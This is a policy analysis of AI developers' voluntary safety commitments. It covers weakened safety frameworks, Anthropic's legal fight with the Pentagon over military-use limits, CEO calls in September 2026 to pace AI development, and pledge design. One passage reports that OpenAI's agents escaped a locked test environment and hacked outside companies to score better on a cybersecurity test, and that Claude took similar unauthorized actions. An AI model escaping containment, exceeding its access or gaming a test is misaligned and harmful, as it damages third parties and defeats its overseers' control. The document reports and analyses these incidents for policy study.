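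Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth despite its weaker commitment, so the ranking does not reliably show which companies kept a promise to pause.

The panel was not neutral. It included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, researchers with serious concerns about advanced AI, and the institute has long advocated aggressive action. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies that publish their models' weights. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about the four companies depends less on the reviewers' opinions because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, though people will disagree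 about what counts as weakening.

### Commitments that held

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Its policy required them because the company could no longer show that the model was safely below that threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

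Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like the policy. The classifiers had to work in every product and on partners' platforms, and somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. This required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public promise gave them a reason to do so.

Anthropic kept its promise, but in the same month it made the security half easier to keep. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that a few employees made little difference to the risks concerned. Karnofsky wrote that protecting against such people would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without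 some of its most prominent new controls.

Anthropic has kept smaller promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. The goals that replaced its stricter commitments are not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one of them in October, almost three months early. The goal, which Anthropic set and judged itself, was to build an automated system for attacking its own safeguards that would find at least as much as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty.

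Anthropic could keep all of these promises without stopping work. It said that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The promises therefore show that a voluntary framework can change what a company does, but they provide little evidence about whether one can make a company give up a lead.

### Competition or conformity

In their published explanations, none of the companies cites a rival's rewritten framework as a reason for rewriting its own. Anthropic cited what careless rivals might do if it paused, and OpenAI's clause concerns what a rival might release. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, complained to *TIME* about competitors' speed, saying the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while they were "blazing ahead". Barclays, by contrast, said it was leaving the banking alliance because other banks had left.

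Anthropic doesn't seem to have waited for others to go first, as it would have in a threshold cascade. Karnofsky knew that people would see Anthropic as the first to abandon the ambition openly, and he wished the change had come sooner. He had been pushing for it for about a year, so he started around the time of OpenAI's April 2025 clause or a little before. The order of the public announcements alone would suggest that Anthropic was following OpenAI.

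The table's predictions for competition fit better on timing and on support for a rule that binds everyone. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do a junior researcher's work. Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed safety case. The next threshold, which Karnofsky feared, would have required security against states. Anthropic also said the best solution was for outside bodies to govern all frontier developers.

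This evidence comes mostly from the company itself, and competition is a more flattering reason than a loss of interest in safety. The rivals' carelessness was also still hypothetical. Anthropic also blamed the political climate, so a common shock probably contributed, although Karnofsky said he had given up on sufficient regulation well before the change. Overall, competition explains Anthropic's reversal better than conformity does. For Google DeepMind and Meta, there is too little on record to choose between the two explanations.

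Conformity could still affect what other developers do next. Williams and Freund worry that they will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable. An information cascade is also possible. Anthropic had more experience with such a policy than anyone else, so other companies might take its word that a promise to pause doesn't work. The July 2026 index can't show whether this has begun, because it lists four companies that weakened their commitments without showing who influenced whom.

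Anthropic's later conduct complicates the explanation that companies weakened their commitments because of competition. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's policy did not require either step, and its rivals had not agreed to do the same.

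Anthropic's shares rose when it paused, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that a lone pause may be less costly than Anthropic had argued, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter. Karnofsky had worried about a pause that could last years. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks and a rising share price probably don't meet that standard.

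## Limits on military use and the cost of holding out

AI companies have also promised to limit what armed forces may do with their models. Most of the pressure to loosen those promises has come from one customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### From bans to contracts

In January 2024 OpenAI replaced its usage policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses with narrower rules against developing weapons and harming people. It said it wanted simpler principles, and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its own ban so that US agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, arguing that America and its allies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge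 not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after staff protested against a drone project. It cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead.

None of the three companies said it was following another. Google may have found its change easier to defend because Meta had made a similar argument three months earlier, but the companies also all hoped to sell to the Pentagon. By the end of that summer, the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

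Anthropic was willing to do military work too. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of the dispute that followed. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

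### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic told the magazine that the Pentagon's final compromise came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

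Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, the day the company's weaker safety policy took effect. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic didn't agree by the end of that week, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

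| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation; OpenAI reaches its own deal |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two laws |
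| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California judge temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules against it |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

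Trump posted his order more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth's post went beyond the label, barring every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI published the main clauses of its deal with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from controlling autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI listed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

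The wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's because it prohibits autonomous weapons only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The clause on testing weapons cites a directive by date, but the clause on human control, as published, has no date.

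OpenAI has more technical control, however. It runs its models only in the cloud, operates its own filters and has staff with security clearances involved. Anthropic's limits existed only in writing, because once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. OpenAI may therefore be better able to enforce its promise, even though that promise is weaker. Amodei disagreed and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

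On 2 March OpenAI added a term barring intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This is the clearest case of a rival tightening its terms after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said the change made shared principles explicit. But *From oversight to coercion* (Miami Herald, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

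According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed a classified agreement in April.

### Two courts disagree

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The company had worked under the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its products and gave it security clearance. Officials first suggested that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk after newspapers reported the dispute. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misapplied a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

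The Washington appeals court considered the designation under the second law, a 2018 procurement act. It ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The act defines a supply-chain risk partly by verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". Anthropic argued that these imply hostile intent, but the majority ruled that the company's actions mattered, not its motives, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about deception and subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract.

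The laws differ, which explains part of the disagreement, but the appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the judges treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Lin did not think unpredictability was a sufficient reason, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

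Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but block Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

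### What the refusal cost and gained

Anthropic risked its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, but it is unclear whether or when the Pentagon ended it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But in the California case, the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

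The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company forecast that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters reports that the company says it has already lost billions, but Lin's order gives that figure only as a forecast of losses if the measures came back into force.

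The losses she says have already happened are smaller. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented much of the harm, so Anthropic's good results don't show that defying the Pentagon costs a company little. The law firms that sued the government had similar protection.

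The government also still wanted the product. A week after the ban, the military was still using Claude to choose targets in Iran, according to the Miami Herald article. In April the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited by Lin. A supplier with a less useful product might have suffered much more.

Anthropic won public backing from some of its rivals' staff. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the Washington case. OpenAI took the work but defended Anthropic's right to refuse. Its management told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk and asked it to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had received.

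Outside the industry, 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in the Washington case. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says it filed the only brief supporting the government in that case. These briefs show that Anthropic had influential supporters, but they are weak evidence of public opinion.

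### Whether a supplier should decide

The institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a danger even if it never intends sabotage. The Pentagon worried that a commander under attack would have to wait for a software company's approval. According to Emil Michael, the official who made the case for the designation, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

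On this view, a company that drops its limits may be sincerely deferring to an elected government. It may have cared about those limits all along, and dropping them isn't necessarily a retreat from safety. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should fix it, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei.

This is a good argument against letting a supplier control military operations, and Anthropic accepted much of it. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. But a government's right to decide how it fights doesn't obviously include a right to force a particular company to help or to scare off that company's other customers. A supplier can defer to the government and still say what its product can't do, and if Claude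 was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon needed to know.

### One buyer, several bargains

In the Miami Herald article, the philosopher Michael Gregory describes the episode as a prisoner's dilemma that the government deliberately maintains. A company that keeps its limits loses contracts to one that doesn't. His account fits Hegseth's remark about other vendors but leaves out the government's power over the companies as a group. Even if every developer had refused, Hegseth could have tried to use the Defense Production Act.

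One company's concession can also hurt the others by changing the buyer's options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pentagon would lose 10 units of value by going without any frontier model and 2 by accepting the two limits. If every developer insists on the limits and the Pentagon can't compel them, its best option is to accept. Once one developer offers an equally good model without limits, the Pentagon loses nothing by turning the rest away. Those developers all lose their bargaining power at once, even if none of them cares about its reputation or thinks its rival chose wisely.

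OpenAI took on classified work just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, so its part in the dispute doesn't look like a threshold cascade. OpenAI had previously held back because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz adds in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI had been happy to let Anthropic carry the burden. OpenAI filled the vacancy left by Anthropic's exclusion under terms of its own.

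The earlier policy changes are harder to classify, because a company may have relaxed its rules after seeing a rival do so without much damage. Still, separate bargains with one powerful buyer explain the record better than companies copying one another. The bargains affected each other mainly through the Pentagon, which could use each new supplier as leverage against the next.

The September ruling could affect companies that have never negotiated with Hegseth. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling puts suppliers at risk of exclusion for enforcing ordinary contract terms. Some companies may drop their limits on military use before anyone asks them to. If several do so in the next few months, they will more likely be responding to the ruling than copying one another.

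## September 2026: a run of endorsements for slower AI development

If one company's retreat from a promise can encourage rivals to retreat, one company's restraint might also encourage theirs. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the heads of four leading AI developers called for slower progress. Their statements, and what their companies did over the next eleven weeks, are the best available test of whether conformity can lead companies to adopt restraint as well as abandon it.

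### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because they saw each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary and were not asking for an immediate one.

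The people who signed the letter may have been revealing a view they had kept to themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who had thought that few others shared her worries could now see how many colleagues and competitors did.

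But the letter showed how many people held a view that their companies had largely voiced already, so signing it was hardly an act of defiance. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In June, Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

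A wider gap between staff and management appeared in November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Neither company had taken a position close to that, and the July letter was too mild to reveal the gap.

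### Nine hours on a Saturday

Two companies had slowed down before any of the September statements. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said that "we may have to pace" AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

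Anthropic then found similar incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. Soon afterwards, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the danger to humanity.

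Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on 12 September, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Who | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Publishes a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
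| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most developers their chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

The proposal they endorsed asked little of them at first. In the essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the OpenAI incident had convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

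1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training, and that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. An executive could therefore agree with the whole essay without delaying any models.

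### Why they agreed

The agreement doesn't look much like people revealing views they had kept private. Altman had talked about pacing in July, and Google's Stephanie Chan wrote in a comment on the employees' letter that Hassabis had publicly supported being able to slow down. Musk is the exception, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier joint calls. He may have held this opinion privately for some time, formed it that summer, or seen an advantage in expressing it.

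Some of this was clearly imitation. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to Amodei or his essay, whereas none of the companies that rewrote their safety frameworks cited a rival's new text. Without the essay, the three would surely not have spoken on the same Saturday. By the evening, people would have noticed if Google had said nothing, so Hassabis may have felt some pressure to reply.

The order of the endorsements doesn't fit a simple threshold cascade, though. Musk had been the most reluctant of the four, so he should have endorsed slower development last, after the others had made it safe to do so, but he was second, when only one rival had spoken. An information cascade fits no better, because Amodei's most alarming evidence came from OpenAI's own incident, which Altman knew more about than Amodei did.

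A common shock explains more, since all the developers had just watched AI agents break into real companies. An election was also 51 days away, and Berkowitz describes legislators urging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a few days after the statements, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These pressures had been building for weeks, so they explain why the executives were ready to agree but not why they all did so on one day. Huang faced the same election but reached the opposite conclusion, perhaps because a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's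 sales.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, thought the endorsements were strategic. On 12 September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture here means large companies shaping the rules to shut out smaller ones. Sacks renewed his criticism in November, when Amodei set out a plan for legislation. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a company with many small custom models can't.

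That is a fair description of who could most easily comply with such rules, but it doesn't show why the executives wanted them. A company that wanted to hobble start-ups would ask for a law that binds its rivals, but so would one that sincerely wanted a slower race and couldn't slow down alone. Sacks's dare is a better test of their motives than his theory, because a company that only wanted favourable rules would have little reason to accept disadvantages before the rules existed. Altman had already said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, and that it would copy Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

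The most plausible account combines these explanations. The incidents and the political threat gave all four companies reason to favour a slowdown in principle, and Amodei's essay gave them an occasion to say so together. Their later actions are evidence of how much they meant it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

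| Layer | Who runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams that build and release models | Monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, and keeping it from hacking systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checking that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assessing whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receiving reports from the other three and making sure problems are fixed |

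The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is more specific than the 2023 White House commitments, which provided for no monitoring. But nobody enforces it, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals and the public might never learn of a bad audit. The four layers also do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so Huang could sign the accord less than three weeks after opposing a slowdown. For the same reason, Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

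The signatories and the White House interpreted the accord differently. Trump compared it to "a constitution", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both views, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An administration that didn't want regulation could treat the accord as a reason to do no more, while a company that did could treat it as a first step.

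The accord interfered little with business. While OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was at the White House that day, Altman launched a range of more autonomous products at the company's developer conference. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What the companies did next

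By early December, Anthropic had gone furthest. It had given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson, which fulfilled the one promise Amodei had made unconditionally in September. On 30 November he announced several more steps:

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
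- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested it further.
- As an experiment, it would not use a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities until 14 days after training.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior leaders from the teams that build models.

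Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no incident had prompted it.

Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might take over AI research, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic is holding back one training run, but not the research that improves later runs.

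The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if it lasted. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the automation of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited, again because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of figures come from one model, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

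In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Even a 60-day wait would be much shorter than that. The statistician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when it needed to stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

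These estimates measure only lost time. Making Anthropic's weights much harder to steal before it trains a more capable model could help a good deal, even if dangerous capabilities are barely delayed. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before anyone has to rely on one.

It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by taking these steps. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished training one set of models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though the evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to. Moving more than a hundred people off the teams that build models is harder to explain as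 something the company would have done anyway.

Anthropic's rivals did much less that the public could see:

| Company | Public steps from 12 September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promised to admit outside evaluators; put off its stock market listing, citing safety work; signed the accord; proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's capabilities |
| Google | Signed the accord; Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI |
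| Meta | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Signed the accord |

Postponing its listing may have been costly for OpenAI, which gave up a chance to raise money from the public. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and a company can stay private without slowing its research. Altman said in September that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen listed steps taken that week by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all of which were statements. They found "no new laws, no real enforcement" since September.

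The table may omit slowdowns that companies did not announce. Anthropic's rivals had also known about its training delay for less than a week, which left them little time to copy it.

### Why agreement spread further than delay

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training at different times, each after its own models had hacked other companies, and neither waited for a rival's statement. On 12 September, endorsements of slower development spread through four companies in nine hours, but afterwards the only developer known to have delayed a model without such an incident was Anthropic, whose chief executive had made the first statement.

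Game 2, described earlier, helps explain the difference. In that game, a company gets 3 if both companies hold back, 2 if it alone races and 1 if both race. Even a company that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it too has reason to announce that it favours restraint. The rival therefore can't learn from the announcement what the company will do.

A step that lowers a company's own payoff can be more informative. Suppose the rival will hold back only if our company first takes a step that lowers its payoff by c, and that otherwise both will race and get 1. If our company means to hold back, taking the step gives it 3 − c, which is better than 1 if c is less than 2. If it means to race, taking the step gives it 2 − c, which is better than 1 only if c is less than 1. So if c is between 1 and 2, only a company that means to hold back will take the step, and the rival can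 believe the signal. In Game 1, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no company means to hold back and the signal is useless.

On this reasoning, Anthropic's delay should persuade its rivals only if they think it hurt the company. A 7% rise in the share price and an estimated delay of two to three days make that harder to believe. Amodei has also made clear that he won't stop alone. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

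Amodei does expect other companies to copy Anthropic, for reasons that have little to do with signalling. He wrote in November that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for researchers can lead companies to conform in ways that favour restraint. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, may be an example. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and adopting a practice like that harms a developer far less than losing its lead would.

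Anthropic has also faced such pressure. Days before the company went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Anthropic recruits on its reputation for caution, so it has good reason to respond to such critics, and they may have influenced its November steps more than its rivals' September statements did. The same criticism would probably influence xAI and Meta less, because they have less of a reputation for caution to protect.

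The statements could still matter. Employees, journalists and legislators can now quote the heads of four developers in favour of a slower pace, and those leaders will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring one. If another developer delays a model in the next few months without having had an incident or being legally required to, that would be the first good evidence that commercially harmful restraint can spread between companies.

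## Designing a pledge that survives an exit

Companies can write terms into a pledge, without a legislature, that make signatories less likely to follow one another out. How well this works depends heavily on which signatories the terms affect. In the invented example with six AI companies, D leaves unprompted and a government then forces out A, which brings the share that has left to 40%. The other four companies follow. The table shows what happens if some of those four have higher thresholds.

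| Change | Who follows A out | Weight still in the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | E, F, C and B | 0 |
| C's threshold rises from 25% to 60% | E, F, B and C | 0 |
| C's and B's thresholds both rise to 60% | E and F | 45 |
| E's, F's and C's thresholds all rise to 45% | Nobody | 60 |

Steadying only C does not keep any company in the pledge. E and F still leave, bringing the total to 55%, above B's threshold of 45%. B then leaves, raising the total to 80%, and C leaves last.

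A company can't raise its threshold by decree, though. The terms have to change what it expects to lose by staying or by leaving.

### Pledges that depend on who else has joined

A company that signs a conditional pledge, or assurance contract, has no obligations until a stated number or share of others have signed too. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Because no company has to fear being the only one bound, a conditional pledge suits an assurance game (Game 2 in the earlier tables), in which a company would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too. Governments used this design for the Paris Agreement on climate change, which took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

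A minimum membership gets a pledge started. To protect it from exits, companies also need a floor, a share below which the pledge releases everyone. After D and A leave, companies with a combined weight of 60 remain. If the floor is 60, the next exit releases all the others, so a company that leaves to get ahead of its rivals won't be racing alone for long.

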